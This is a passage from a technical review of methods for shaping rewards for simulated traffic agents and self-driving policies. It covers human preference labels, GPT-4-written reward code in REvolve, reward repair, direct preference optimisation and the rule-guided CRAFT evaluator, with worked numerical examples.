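The training objective that the learned reward is added to also matters. In TrafficRLHF, the original loss has no explicit collision penalty, because it mainly keeps the agents close to recorded driving. Keeping them close is still useful, since it discourages odd behaviour that the raters never saw.

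Li and colleagues tested such a term by rewarding their planner for matching recorded aggressive drives and adding a loss that encouraged it to keep producing its earlier trajectories. With a weight of 0.1 on this loss, the average distance from the aggressive drives fell from 1.49 to 1.18 metres, and the variety of the planner's trajectories stayed at 0.36 on their scale. Without the loss, the distance fell only slightly further, to 1.13 metres, but the variety dropped to 0.25. For traffic agents, that small gain would not justify the drop in variety, because a test needs some drivers who go ahead of the self-driving car and some who wait.

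Adding the learned reward to the old one has a drawback too, because any mistakes in the old one remain. If a written reward penalises every lane change, a rater's preference for well-timed lane changes has to outweigh that penalty each time. People's judgements can conflict even with a reward that the researchers treat as correct. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), volunteers compared pairs of robot movements, and in some kinds of comparison most preferred the one that this reward scored lower, because the other looked clumsy. Replacing the old reward makes sense in such cases, provided the raters have judged everything that matters, including crashes.

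### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on traffic agents has tended not to use human raters, perhaps because of the labelling time, which Tian and Goel estimated at 633 days. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, for example, automatic checks label the agents' behaviour as reasonable or abnormal. The closest recent studies that use human judgements are about self-driving cars and racing games.

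Li and colleagues took their examples of preferred driving from 4,489 recorded clips, which they selected using records of drivers taking over from the self-driving system. They used rules to pick out the key moments, and people checked a random sample. They call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it is closer to imitation learning with a carefully chosen set of drivers, because nobody compared rollouts to create the reward.

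Their evaluation, however, included the blind test that TrafficRLHF lacked. Five professional annotators compared the fine-tuned planner with the original in 199 scenes and judged which better matched the aggressive style. They rated the fine-tuned planner better or equal 75 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a version trained by ordinary imitation on the same clips. Because these figures include ties, the fine-tuned planner may not have won more often than it lost. If half of the comparisons were ties, it would have won 25 percent and lost 25 percent. The researchers also selected scenes in which the original planner clearly missed the intended style, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary driving.

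*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that raters' beliefs about a car's abilities also significantly affected their choices when they compared pairs of videos from the CARLA simulator, all of which showed legal driving. A rater who thinks a precise computer is driving may accept a merge that she would call reckless from a human. Raters of traffic agents should therefore know that the simulated cars represent human drivers.

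Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, come closer to the original method. They trained cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where each car started last and chased 19 opponents for three laps. Experts watched videos of 79 races, grouped by car, and ranked each group from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The researchers kept most of the written reward and used the comparisons to refit only two of its weights, for overtaking and collisions.

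The researchers fitted these weights with the Bradley-Terry loss and with a new loss that gives less influence to answers that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen race 3 points below the rejected one. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is then 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, while the slope of the new loss is 0.01. The small slope helps if the rater made a mistake, but if the model is wrong, it may never learn from the answer. The researchers prove that the new loss can tolerate wrong answers, but the proof assumes an extremely steep version of the function, and their experiments used a gentler one.

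| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive, Bradley-Terry loss | 1.4 | near 0 |
| Aggressive, new loss | 2.7 | near 0 |
| Timid, Bradley-Terry loss | 0 | 0.8 |
| Timid, new loss | 0 | 2.4 |

Only two numbers changed, so the effect of the experts' answers on the reward is easy to see. The aggressive rankings removed the collision penalty almost completely, as Wang and colleagues did by replacing their reward. The rankings might even have led to a reward for collisions, but the researchers did not allow negative weights.

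With the new loss, the aggressive cars collided and left the track significantly more often than cars trained on the original reward. They did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions. The timid cars had fewer collisions and finished further back. No new raters judged these races. The researchers chose which policies to evaluate by how strongly each policy showed the intended style, although they did this for every reward.

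The result follows from how the researchers defined "aggressive": more collisions and more driving off the track. The fitted reward reproduced that definition. An engineer who wants pushy drivers in a merging test probably means drivers who accept small gaps and expect others to brake. To get them, she would have to ask the experts about those habits and fix the weight of the collision penalty so that their answers couldn't change it.

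## Correcting a reward through comments, repairs and takeovers

The experts who ranked the Gran Turismo races could not add that an aggressive driver should still avoid crashes. Besides choosing between clips, an expert can comment on the driving, give a reason for her choice, help repair the reward where it fails, or take over the controls. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on self-driving and racing cars, so the results apply only partly to simulated traffic agents.

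### Comments that change the code

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to write driving rewards as short Python programs, and people's reactions to improve them. A self-driving car had to drive for 1,000 steps without crashing in AirSim, a realistic driving simulator. GPT-4 received a description of the task and a list of quantities it could use, such as the car's speed and its last four steering actions.

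One cycle works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the researchers train a separate policy on each.
2. Ten people each compare 20 pairs of videos, which last 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better drive or declare a tie, and tick boxes to show what the car did well or badly.
3. The researchers turn the choices into an Elo rating for each reward function.
4. A template turns the ticks into text. GPT-4 receives this text along with a highly rated reward function, and either changes one term or combines terms from two functions.
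5. The researchers train policies on the new functions, collect new judgements, and keep each function that scores at least the average for its group.

The researchers ran seven rounds and divided the reward functions into 13 groups that developed mostly separately, so that one early success could not displace other ideas. Evaluators gave their "comments" by ticking boxes, so one who disliked the car's hesitation could report it only if there was a box for it.

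In one example from the paper's appendix, the evaluators approved of the car's lane keeping, speed, turns and avoidance of collisions, but not of its steering, which was not smooth enough. The reward function already had a bonus for smooth steering:

old bonus = e^(−c × s/0.1)

Here s is the standard deviation of the last four steering actions, and c is a constant. GPT-4 squared the fraction:

new bonus = e^(−c × (s/0.1)²)

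With c = 1, the change has these effects:

| Variation in steering (s) | Old bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

According to GPT-4's explanation, the new version would tolerate small corrections, penalize erratic steering more, and give the learning algorithm a sharper signal. The first two claims are right, but the third is wrong for a car that steers very erratically, because reducing s from 0.3 to 0.2 used to raise the bonus by 0.09 and now raises it by only 0.02. The highest-rated reward function from the whole search has no square in its smoothness term, so it does not include this edit.

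### How good were the rewritten rewards?

A new group of evaluators compared the best policies from each method, including Eureka, an earlier system that keeps only the best reward function in each round. The researchers also ran both systems without human feedback, replacing the comments with training statistics and the choices with a hand-written score.

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 1586 |
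| REvolve with human feedback | 1575 |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 |
| Policy trained on an expert-written reward | 1397 |

According to the Elo formula, REvolve with human feedback should beat the expert-written reward in 74 percent of comparisons and the automatic version of REvolve in 57 percent. The 57 percent figure is uncertain because a few votes could account for much of the 46-point lead behind it. In the researchers' version of Elo, one win between two equally rated policies opens a gap of 32 points. On the hand-written score, which covers speed, lane position and collisions, REvolve's best reward function got 0.84 with human feedback and 0.81 without, compared with 0.65 for the expert-written reward.

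The expert-written reward also had fewer chances to improve. The researchers list 17 sets of weights they tried for it, while REvolve trained 112 policies (16 in each of seven rounds). The automatic version replaced people's choices as well as their comments, so the experiment did not isolate how much the comments contributed.

The researchers then used the best reward function to train new policies in busier traffic, where other cars were manoeuvring. The car lasted an average of 135 of the 1,000 steps, compared with 71 when trained with the expert-written reward. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the car's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

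The reward function has a flaw that could also matter in traffic. It gives −100 for a collision and −10 for driving slower than 4.5 metres per second, but then limits the total to between −1 and 1, so both penalties become −1. A crash ends the drive, so the car receives this penalty only once, while a car waiting behind an obstacle receives it at every step. Crashing also gives up any later reward, but if the wait is long enough, it still leads to a higher total reward than waiting. The evaluators only watched videos, so they could not see this flaw in the code. A programmer could find it in a few minutes, and would have to fix it before using the reward for a merging car that may need to stop.

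Hazra and colleagues argue that RLHF would need far more than their 1,400 comparisons. They cite a video-classification model trained on 650,000 clips, but they did not run RLHF on the same task. The saving in labels is doubtful, because TrafficRLHF collected judgements on only 500 scenes and Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons even for Atari games. REvolve also needs a lot of computing. One round took about 50 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, so seven rounds would take about two weeks. Its main advantage over RLHF is that people can read and edit the resulting reward function.

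### Reasons attached to a choice

A reason can also affect a reward model directly, without a language model to interpret it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a car-racing game seen from above, in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They first built a simulator by training a network on recordings of the game to predict what happens next. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, and a program cut the drives into short clips.

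The rater says whether each clip in a pair is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If neither is safe, the result is a tie. If both are safe, the rater chooses between them.

In ordinary RLHF, the chosen clip gets a label of 1, which is the probability that the reward model should assign to that choice. Kazantzidis and colleagues used 1 when the other clip was unsafe, but 0.75 when both were safe. In the update rule for the merge example, the factor 1 − P then becomes

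label − P

If the model starts with P = 0.5, a safety answer changes the weights by 0.5 times the feature differences, and an ordinary answer changes them by 0.25 times those differences. The ordinary answer stops having any effect once P reaches 0.75, when the rewards of the two clips differ by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. A safety answer has no such limit and can keep pushing the unsafe clip's reward down. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the reward model will prioritise safety, but it shows only that each safety answer has a stronger effect. The final reward also depends on how many answers of each kind there are and on whether the model can detect the danger.

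The researchers compared three kinds of question, using 500 answers for each. In every version, the car chose its actions without a learned policy. It tried many random sequences of actions in the learned simulator and carried out the start of the one with the highest predicted reward.

| Question | Average time per answer | Time for 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which clip is better? | 7.1 seconds | 59 minutes |
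| Which is better, or are they equal? | 7.4 seconds | 62 minutes |
| Is each clip safe, and if both are, which is better? | 7.9 seconds | 66 minutes |

In ten test drives, the car whose reward used safety reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the other two cars. It slowed down for bends where the others often kept going and slid off the road. It also scored lower for covering the track, but only the difference from the version that allowed ties was significant.

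Setting both labels to 1 reduces the method to ordinary comparisons with ties. The improvement therefore came largely from giving less weight to answers unrelated to safety. The reasons gave the reward model no information about which part of a clip was dangerous.

One person supplied most of the answers. A second person later went through all 600 questions in the safety version, though one or both of them skipped some. Among the pairs that both answered, they disagreed on 2 percent of those with an unsafe clip and 23 percent of those in which both clips were safe. People may agree more easily about danger than about good driving, though it helps that a car on the grass is easy to see.

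The researchers also deliberately made some answers wrong to test how much mistakes mattered. Changing 60 percent of the answers about safe pairs did only modest damage when the labels reflected safety. Wrong answers about unsafe pairs were much more harmful. The method withstood some of these errors when they made up 10 percent of the answers about unsafe pairs, but failed above 15 percent.

A harder version of the game added potholes and slow cars, with a separate label for each danger. In a test with only potholes, a car trained with a label of 1 for driving on the grass and 0.95 for hitting a pothole almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Swapping the labels had the opposite effect.

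The results were less predictable with other cars on the road. Reducing the label for car collisions also led to more pothole hits, because the collisions pushed the car into potholes. Reducing the label for ordinary preferences from 1 to 0.75 had worked well in the simpler game, but here it lowered the rate of car collisions and raised the rates for grass and potholes. Designers would have to adjust the labels by trial and error, much as they do the weights of a hand-written reward.

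The rule of always ranking safe clips above unsafe ones would remove careless drivers from simulated traffic, but tests need them. When an expert ranks a clip lower, "no real driver would do this" might be a more useful reason than "this is unsafe".

### Repairing a written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction:

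repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that outputs a number for each step. This output starts at zero, so the agents first train on the written reward alone. One test is the motorway merge that Pan and colleagues used, in which rewarding average speed taught cars to block the slip road.

In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward and record 19 of its runs. They also record 19 runs by the reference model, which in the traffic test was trained to imitate a few drives by the Intelligent Driver Model. They then compare each of the policy's runs with each of the reference model's, which gives 361 comparisons, and use these to fit g before the next round.

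Including runs from the reference model is useful because the comparisons could only show which way of blocking the slip road was least bad if every run came from a policy that blocked it. A similar problem arose in a simple grid world where a robot had to water tomatoes. A competing repair method, which compared only runs from its own latest policies, kept adjusting the reward for one corner of the grid and never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere.

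The way g is fitted also matters. In the earlier example with ten cars, the average speed was 22.5 metres per second if one car blocked the slip road and 20 if it merged. Suppose these are the written rewards for two runs, and an expert prefers the merge. To put the merge ahead by 1 point, the correction could add 3.5 to the merge or subtract 3.5 from the blocking run, and both would fit the expert's answer equally well.

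The paper chooses between them by adding two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the written reward already ranked a pair correctly, the first penalty is λ times the square of each run's correction. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the second penalty applies only to the run that the expert preferred. Raising the merge by 3.5 would therefore add 3.5²λ, or 12.25λ, to the loss, while lowering the blocking run would add nothing. (The full formula averages each penalty over the pairs.)

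Lowering the reward for the bad run is usually safer because the reference model drives only moderately well. Raising the reward for everything in that model's runs would also reward its mistakes. The researchers saw this happen in the grid world when they left out the two penalties.

This approach suits a written reward that is too high for bad behaviour. Other written rewards are too low for good behaviour, such as one with a comfort term that penalises a driver for braking hard to avoid a crash. The correction then has to raise the reward for good driving, which it can still do because λ shrinks as the written reward ranks more of the collected pairs correctly. In tests with written rewards that were not too high, the method still did better than the alternatives.

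In the traffic test, the policy trained on the repaired reward drove better than the reference model. After two rounds, or 722 comparisons, repair did about as well as RLHF that learned a reward from scratch, and its results were steadier as more comparisons came in. Repair beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of each of the other three tests (pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and the grid world), but not in traffic. When the researchers trained the traffic policy for longer on the repaired reward, the results stayed the same or improved, so the policy did not appear to have found a new loophole.

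However, no people took part. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, which was based on journey time, with some randomness to imitate human inconsistency. A real expert would have to notice differences in journey time across whole runs of 300 steps, and might be distracted by something else. The paper proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference model. But the proof assumes error-free answers, and even the simulated answers contained errors.

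### Taking over the controls

An expert can also watch an agent drive and take over when she dislikes what it is about to do. The recording then contains the action the agent was going to take, the action she took instead, and what happened next. Researchers can use this data to change the policy, the reward or the value estimates.

The most direct way to learn from a takeover is to train the policy to imitate the expert's actions, which is how Hazra and colleagues describe learning from interventions. This needs no reward function. Another option is to add a penalty to the reward at the moment of the takeover, so that the policy learns to avoid actions that make people intervene.

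*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023) changes the value estimates, the Q in the explanation of PPO. An algorithm normally works these out from rewards, but this method sets the reward to zero everywhere and takes the values from the expert's behaviour. Suppose the merging car is about to speed up into too small a gap, and the expert brakes instead. Training then pushes the value of speeding up in that situation towards −1 and the value of braking towards +1.

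The ordinary learning rule then passes these values back to earlier steps. If γ is 0.9 and braking has a value of 1, the action one step earlier gets 0.9 and the one before that gets 0.81. A few takeovers can therefore affect the values of many steps where nobody intervened. But in this simple calculation, the mistake that made braking necessary also gets 0.9, even though the expert's +1 means only that braking was better than speeding up, not that the situation was good.

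The expert's reaction time is another source of error. If she takes one second to react and the simulator runs at ten steps a second, the takeover may come ten steps after the bad decision. By then, the action she overrides may be reasonable. Her inaction is also ambiguous, since she may approve of the driving or may not be paying attention.

Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that supervising training constantly usually demands too much of people. With simulated traffic, the expert would also have to choose which of up to 128 road users to watch. But the simulator can pause and rewind, so she could watch a finished run, go back to a bad merge and drive that car herself. Tests of self-driving cars produce takeovers without extra work, and Li and colleagues used records of these to find useful clips. But those takeovers reflect what safety drivers will not tolerate, so agents that learned from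 them would probably be more cautious than real traffic.

### Readability, labour and errors

The methods differ in how much work they require and in how easily someone can check the result.

| Method | What changes | Can people read the result? | Work for the expert | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | The code of the reward function | Yes | 1,400 comparisons with ticked boxes | The language model introduces a new flaw |
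| Reasons | The labels used to fit a reward model | Only the label values | 500 answers in about an hour | A wrong safety judgement has a large effect |
| Repairs | A correction added to the written reward | Only the written part | 361 comparisons per round, so far made by a program | Faults that never appear in the runs remain |
| Takeovers | The policy, the reward or the value estimates | Only if the takeover changes a readable reward | Supervision while the agent drives | A late reaction blames the wrong action |

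The number of answers can be a poor guide to the amount of work. Watching all of REvolve's pairs one video at a time, at 35 seconds per video, would take about 27 hours. Tian and Goel's participants needed 29 seconds to compare scenes with 40 road users. At that pace, one round of 361 repair comparisons would take about three hours. Much of that work would be repetitive, since the comparisons involve only 38 different runs. A person could probably sort those runs into a few groups much faster.

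If engineers know that the cars are blocking the slip road because the reward uses average speed, they can replace average speed with journey time. A learned repair is more useful when experts can see that the driving is wrong but nobody knows which part of the reward is responsible. Engineers could then look for the steps where the correction is most negative. If most of these steps involve cars standing still on the slip road, the engineers could add a term for that to the reward, remove the network and check whether the new reward works just as well.

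## Preferences taken from recorded driving and automatic rules

A Waymo scene contains up to 128 road users, and Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need 633 days to label the comparisons in their main experiment. They instead used a program that ranked rollouts by how closely each matched the driving log of the same scene. Other researchers use a program to check rollouts against written rules. In *VL-DPO* (2026), a model that can interpret images chooses between possible paths for a self-driving car.

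Fatigue and boredom don't affect a program, but unlike a person, it can respond only to what someone has programmed it to measure. A driving log records only what one driver did, so it doesn't show whether people would have accepted a different merge.

### Measuring the distance from a log

Tian and Goel trained a small traffic model to imitate Waymo logs, picking each agent's next move from a list of 169 accelerations. They used this reference model to generate 64 rollouts for each training scene. A program then paired the 16 rollouts nearest to the log with the 16 farthest from it and labelled the nearer one in each pair as preferred, which gave 16 comparisons per scene. It left out the 32 in between, where a ranking mistake would be more likely.

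Tian and Goel describe each agent at each moment by five features: whether it is colliding, its distance from the road edge, its distance from other road users, how hard it is accelerating or steering, and its speed. They then use *optimal transport*, which pairs each moment of a rollout with a moment of the log so that the average difference in features is as small as possible. Ranking rollouts by their distance from the logged path would work poorly, because it would penalise reasonable driving that differs from the log.

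This example uses only speed, at three moments:

| | Speeds (m/s) | Best pairing with the log | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 20, 22, 24 | | |
| Rollout A | 24, 22, 20 | 20–20, 22–22, 24–24 | 0 |
| Rollout B | 20, 20, 21 | 20–20, 20–22, 21–24 | 1.7 |

Rollout A gets a perfect result even though the car slows down where the real driver sped up. Like Waymo's realism score, the pairing ignores the order of events, so it can miss a badly timed manoeuvre if the overall mix of features is right.

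The five features have weights of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1, in the order listed above. Suppose the car in rollout A touches another car at one of the three moments. The collision feature is 1 instead of 0, which its weight turns into a difference of 10, or 3.3 when averaged over the three moments. This makes rollout A farther from the log than rollout B. One moment of contact counts as much as a speed error of 10 metres per second, or only 10 km/h if the designer measures speed in km/h. These weights are as arbitrary as those in a hand-written reward.

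The program adds up the distances of all the agents, so a preferred rollout can still contain some bad driving. The program also copies any mistakes in the log. If Cornelisse is right about the falsely marked collisions in the Waymo data, the program gives credit to a rollout in which the same car actually crashes, because that matches the log.

### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method developed for language models, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly.

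It relies on a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that does best under such a penalty as

π = π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z

Here π is the new probability of a rollout, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, r is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

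r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z

Z is the same for every rollout from the same start, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on that difference, so researchers can replace r with β log(π / π_ref) in the usual loss and train the policy to predict the preferences. A rollout's reward then measures how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the reference policy.

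Suppose the reference model produces a tight merge with probability 0.7 and a roomy one with probability 0.3, and the comparisons favour the roomy one. With β = 1, the policy's probabilities imply these predictions:

| New probability of the roomy merge | New probability of the tight merge | Implied difference in reward | Predicted chance that the roomy merge is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
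| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.23 | 0.90 |

If the roomy merge wins 70 percent of comparisons, training should stop at equal probabilities, but if it always wins, the loss sets no stopping point.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) links the probability of an action to its advantage, the quantity that PPO estimates with a critic. Tian and Goel extend this method to many agents. They add up log(π / π_ref) over all the steps of a rollout, giving later steps less weight, and compare the totals for the preferred and rejected rollouts. (Their printed formula maximises the loss, which must be a slip, because that would teach the model to prefer the worse rollouts.)

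This needs much less computing than PPO. Tian and Goel put it at 16 percent of the computing used for the original training. But all the rollouts come from the reference model, so if the updated policy develops a new unwanted behaviour, no comparison will penalise it. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well policies trained this way handle unfamiliar situations compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

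Like comparisons by human raters, the program's comparisons can make rare behaviour much rarer. Suppose one merge in 100 is careless, both in the logs and in the reference model's rollouts. An ordinary rollout will then be closer to the log than a careless one about 99 times out of 100. With β = 1, fitting these answers exactly multiplies the odds of an ordinary merge by 99, raising them from 99:1 to about 9,800:1. Training on the comparisons therefore almost eliminates careless merges from the model's behaviour, even though the logs contain the right number of them. With β = 10, the odds would rise only to about 157:1.

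### What improved

Tian and Goel tested several ways of using the logs, always starting from the same reference model:

| Training signal | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None (the reference model) | 0.721 |
| Ranking by all five features | 0.739 |
| Ranking by collisions only | 0.724 |
| Ranking by progress only | 0.710 |
| Ranking by comfort only | 0.705 |
| Ranking by path error | 0.714 |
| Imitating the 32 nearest rollouts | 0.723 |
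| Preferring the log to every rollout | 0.720 |

The full method scored highest, though still below models with 3 million parameters (0.747) and 102 million (0.761). Tian and Goel's model has 1 million, and they expect their method to improve larger models too. They report no margins of error, so the small differences from 0.721 may be due to chance.

Most of the gain came from the map part of the score, which rose from 0.815 to 0.867. The part for other road users rose from 0.778 to 0.786, and the part for speed and acceleration fell slightly, from 0.417 to 0.415. The agents got better at keeping to the road, but their speed and acceleration did not become more lifelike.

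The choice of features mattered more than the use of a ranking. Ranking by comfort or progress alone increased collisions and made the model worse. The successful ranking had an advantage in this test because the realism score uses the same kinds of features. The distance and the score are calculated differently, but a model trained to match the logged distances from the road edge is likely to do well on a score that uses them.

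The paper does not report how often the program agreed with the five people who ranked simulations in Tian and Goel's timing study, though that comparison would have been a more direct test.

Training the model to imitate the nearest rollouts helped little. The good and bad rollouts came from the same model and had much in common, so imitating the good ones made the bad ones more probable too. Training on comparisons between them raised the probability of the good rollouts and lowered that of the bad ones.

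Training the model to prefer the log to every rollout failed for a different reason. The reference model had already learned to give the logs a high probability, and further training mostly raised that probability. The resulting model ranked pairs of rollouts in the same order as the distance measure only 52 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the full method.

In a separate experiment, Tian and Goel trained a network to tell recorded driving from simulated rollouts. It was right 83 percent of the time, but it relied heavily on how smooth the paths were. It gave a scene with zigzagging but otherwise human-like driving a 0.19 chance of being preferred, and one with smooth paths and cars stuck on the road a 0.88 chance. TrafficRLHF, which sometimes treated the recorded driving as the preferred example, could learn a similar shortcut.

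### When a few preferences are worse than none

Tian and Goel also varied the number of comparisons. With an average of 0.5 per training scene, the fine-tuned model was less realistic than the reference model, and it improved on the reference model only when they used many more comparisons.

They attribute this to overoptimisation, in which the policy fits an incomplete signal so closely that its driving gets worse. They measured how far the policy had moved from the reference model. With few comparisons, moving away made the driving less realistic. With more comparisons, the same amount of movement brought a larger gain, but realism eventually fell as the policy moved further. Repetition may explain part of the damage, because if every version trained for the same number of steps, each comparison in the smallest set came up 32 times as often as each one in the full set.

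Half a comparison per scene would mean about 240,000 comparisons across all 487,000 Waymo training scenes. At the pace assumed in the 633-day estimate, one person would need 59 eight-hour days to make them, and the model would still get worse. TrafficRLHF collected at most 2,500 comparisons, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because it used them to fit a reward model, which may need fewer. Still, anyone planning to train a traffic model directly on a few thousand human comparisons should first check that they improve the model.

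CRAFT, a 2026 system that learns from rules instead of recorded driving, shows a similar pattern. It trains an evaluator to steer a traffic simulator away from bad driving. Without the evaluator, 15.7 percent of scenes contained a collision. The rate was 19.4 percent with an evaluator trained on a tenth of the data, 15.9 percent with half the data, and 10.8 percent with all of it.

### Stops without a visible cause

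*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, the paper that introduces CRAFT, begins with the problem that most driving logs are incomplete. They come from a single car's sensors, which cannot see behind a lorry or beyond their range. If the car ahead brakes for an obstacle that the sensors miss, the log contains a stop with no recorded cause, and a model trained on it can learn to stop on an empty road.

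The paper illustrates this with a logged car that slows down and disappears from the recording after about four seconds. CAT-K, a traffic model trained on such logs, copied the slowdown and stopped in the middle of the road with nothing in front of it. With CRAFT, the car kept moving. The stop received the higher realism score, 0.612 compared with 0.510 for CRAFT.

Ranking rollouts by their distance from the log has the same weakness. If the log contains an unexplained stop, Tian and Goel's program will rank the rollouts that reproduce it higher.

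CRAFT's researchers ran CAT-K 32 times from each of 15,000 starting points. In simulation, the position of every road user is known, so nothing is hidden from the program that labels the driving. It marks an agent's behaviour at a given moment as abnormal if the agent:

- collides with another road user
- stops without a vehicle ahead, a red light or a sharp turn
- runs a red light or stays put at a green one
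- leaves the road
- drives the wrong way
- jitters back and forth.

About 13 percent of the labels were negative. Collisions accounted for 38 percent of these and abnormal stops for 27 percent. Abnormal stops can have causes other than missing context, so their share doesn't measure how often missing context is the cause.

The researchers then trained the evaluator to predict the labels. They also trained it to score normal driving above a later failure in the same rollout, and to score an agent's good behaviour at a given moment above its bad behaviour at the same moment in other rollouts. Each label belongs to one agent at one moment, so the evaluator does not have to infer which agent made a scene worse, as a reward model trained on whole-scene comparisons does.

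CRAFT leaves the simulator's network unchanged. At each step, the simulator proposes 32 likely moves for each agent, and the evaluator gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. The new probabilities are

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(2s)

Suppose a car on an empty road has a 0.6 probability of braking and a 0.4 probability of continuing, and the evaluator scores braking 0.2 and continuing 0.9. CRAFT then lowers the probability of braking to 0.27 and raises that of continuing to 0.73. Direct preference optimisation makes the same kind of adjustment but builds it into the policy, whereas CRAFT makes it while the agents drive.

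The scores can multiply the odds between two moves by at most e², or about 7.4, and a move outside the 32 proposals cannot be chosen. In one failed example, a car slowed down unnecessarily at a T-junction because the moves that would have kept it going were not among the proposals.

### How much the evaluator added

The paper claims a 31.2 percent cut in collisions and a 33.2 percent cut in traffic violations, which are the best results from two different simulators. The table shows the share of scenes with at least one event.

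| Simulator | Guidance | Collisions | Traffic-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | None | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| CAT-K | Rules alone | 15.5% | 36.7% |
| CAT-K | CRAFT | 10.8% | 26.6% |
| SMART | None | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| SMART | CRAFT | 11.9% | 25.9% |

Violations fell by 27 percent with CAT-K, and collisions fell by 21 percent with SMART. These are still large improvements, but no simulator achieved both headline figures.

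Applying the rules directly to each proposed move had almost no effect. A collision rule reacts only once the cars touch, which is usually too late to avoid the crash. The evaluator had learned what tends to precede abnormal events, and its score fell below 0.5 at least a second before 49 percent of them.

That foresight seems to be the evaluator's main advantage. When the researchers kept the best 32 of 64 finished CAT-K rollouts, collisions remained in 12.8 percent of scenes if they selected by the rules and 13.9 percent if they used the evaluator. The rules are therefore at least as good for judging finished driving. If a test doesn't need to generate traffic as it runs, discarding bad rollouts is simpler and needs no evaluator, although CRAFT reduced collisions further.

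CRAFT also lowered CAT-K's realism score from 0.765 to 0.719. The paper argues that the score rewards models for copying logs that lack context. The stopped-car example supports this, as does the overall spread of speeds across scenes, which moved slightly closer to that of real traffic. But loss of variety is another likely cause. Without CRAFT, CAT-K's rollouts were 3.9 metres from the logged path on average, and the closest of the 32 was 2.0 metres away. With CRAFT, the average was 3.5 metres and the closest was 3.3. Since the closest rollout was barely closer than the average, the 32 were probably very similar, which would be a serious drawback in a merging test.

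Stronger guidance made the driving worse. These results are for CAT-K, where strength is the number that multiplies s in the formula:

| Strength | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 15.7% | 15.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 19.4% | 31.1% |

At a guidance strength of 20, the agents mostly chose whatever the evaluator scored highest, and collisions were about twice as common as with no guidance. The evaluator can help correct the simulator's choices, but it can't replace the driving skill the simulator learned from the logs.

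### Choosing the rules

CRAFT's tests count much the same faults as its labels, so they show that the evaluator learned the rules, not that the rules are right. The rule about stopping is questionable because, as the paper describes it, a merging driver who stops at the end of the slip road to wait for a gap would be at fault, since there is no vehicle ahead, no red light and no sharp turn. Training on that label would encourage simulated drivers to force their way in. The traffic-light check also flagged violations in 20.7 percent of the recorded scenes. Some of those drivers may have broken the law, but others may have had a good reason to wait at a green light.

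Researchers can decide which rules should outweigh everything else. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) train agents to create difficult situations for a self-driving car. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for ramming the test car and loses 0.6 for driving through a barrier to reach it, while a tight but legal merge earns 0.3. Under a weighted sum, driving through the barrier scores higher, by 0.4 to 0.3. Nie and colleagues avoid this by ranking every path that complies with the map above every path that does not. They use a weighted sum only to compare compliant paths, and ignore pairs with nearly equal scores.

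That sum still needs a weight for aggression and another for realism. Nie and colleagues train two versions of the model with opposite priorities and blend their network parameters, so an engineer can choose a setting between them without retraining. The engineer still has to decide how aggressive the traffic should be, and can only choose among the kinds of aggression the formula measures.

Automatic labels are most reliable for qualities that a program can measure exactly. *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (Cao, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) used a program to compare predicted paths by average speed. In the best of three training runs, adjusting a single control varied the average predicted speed from 3.7 to 8.8 metres per second, and raising it almost never made a road user slower. The researchers have yet to test human preferences, or qualities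 such as aggressiveness that people can compare but that are hard to write as a formula.

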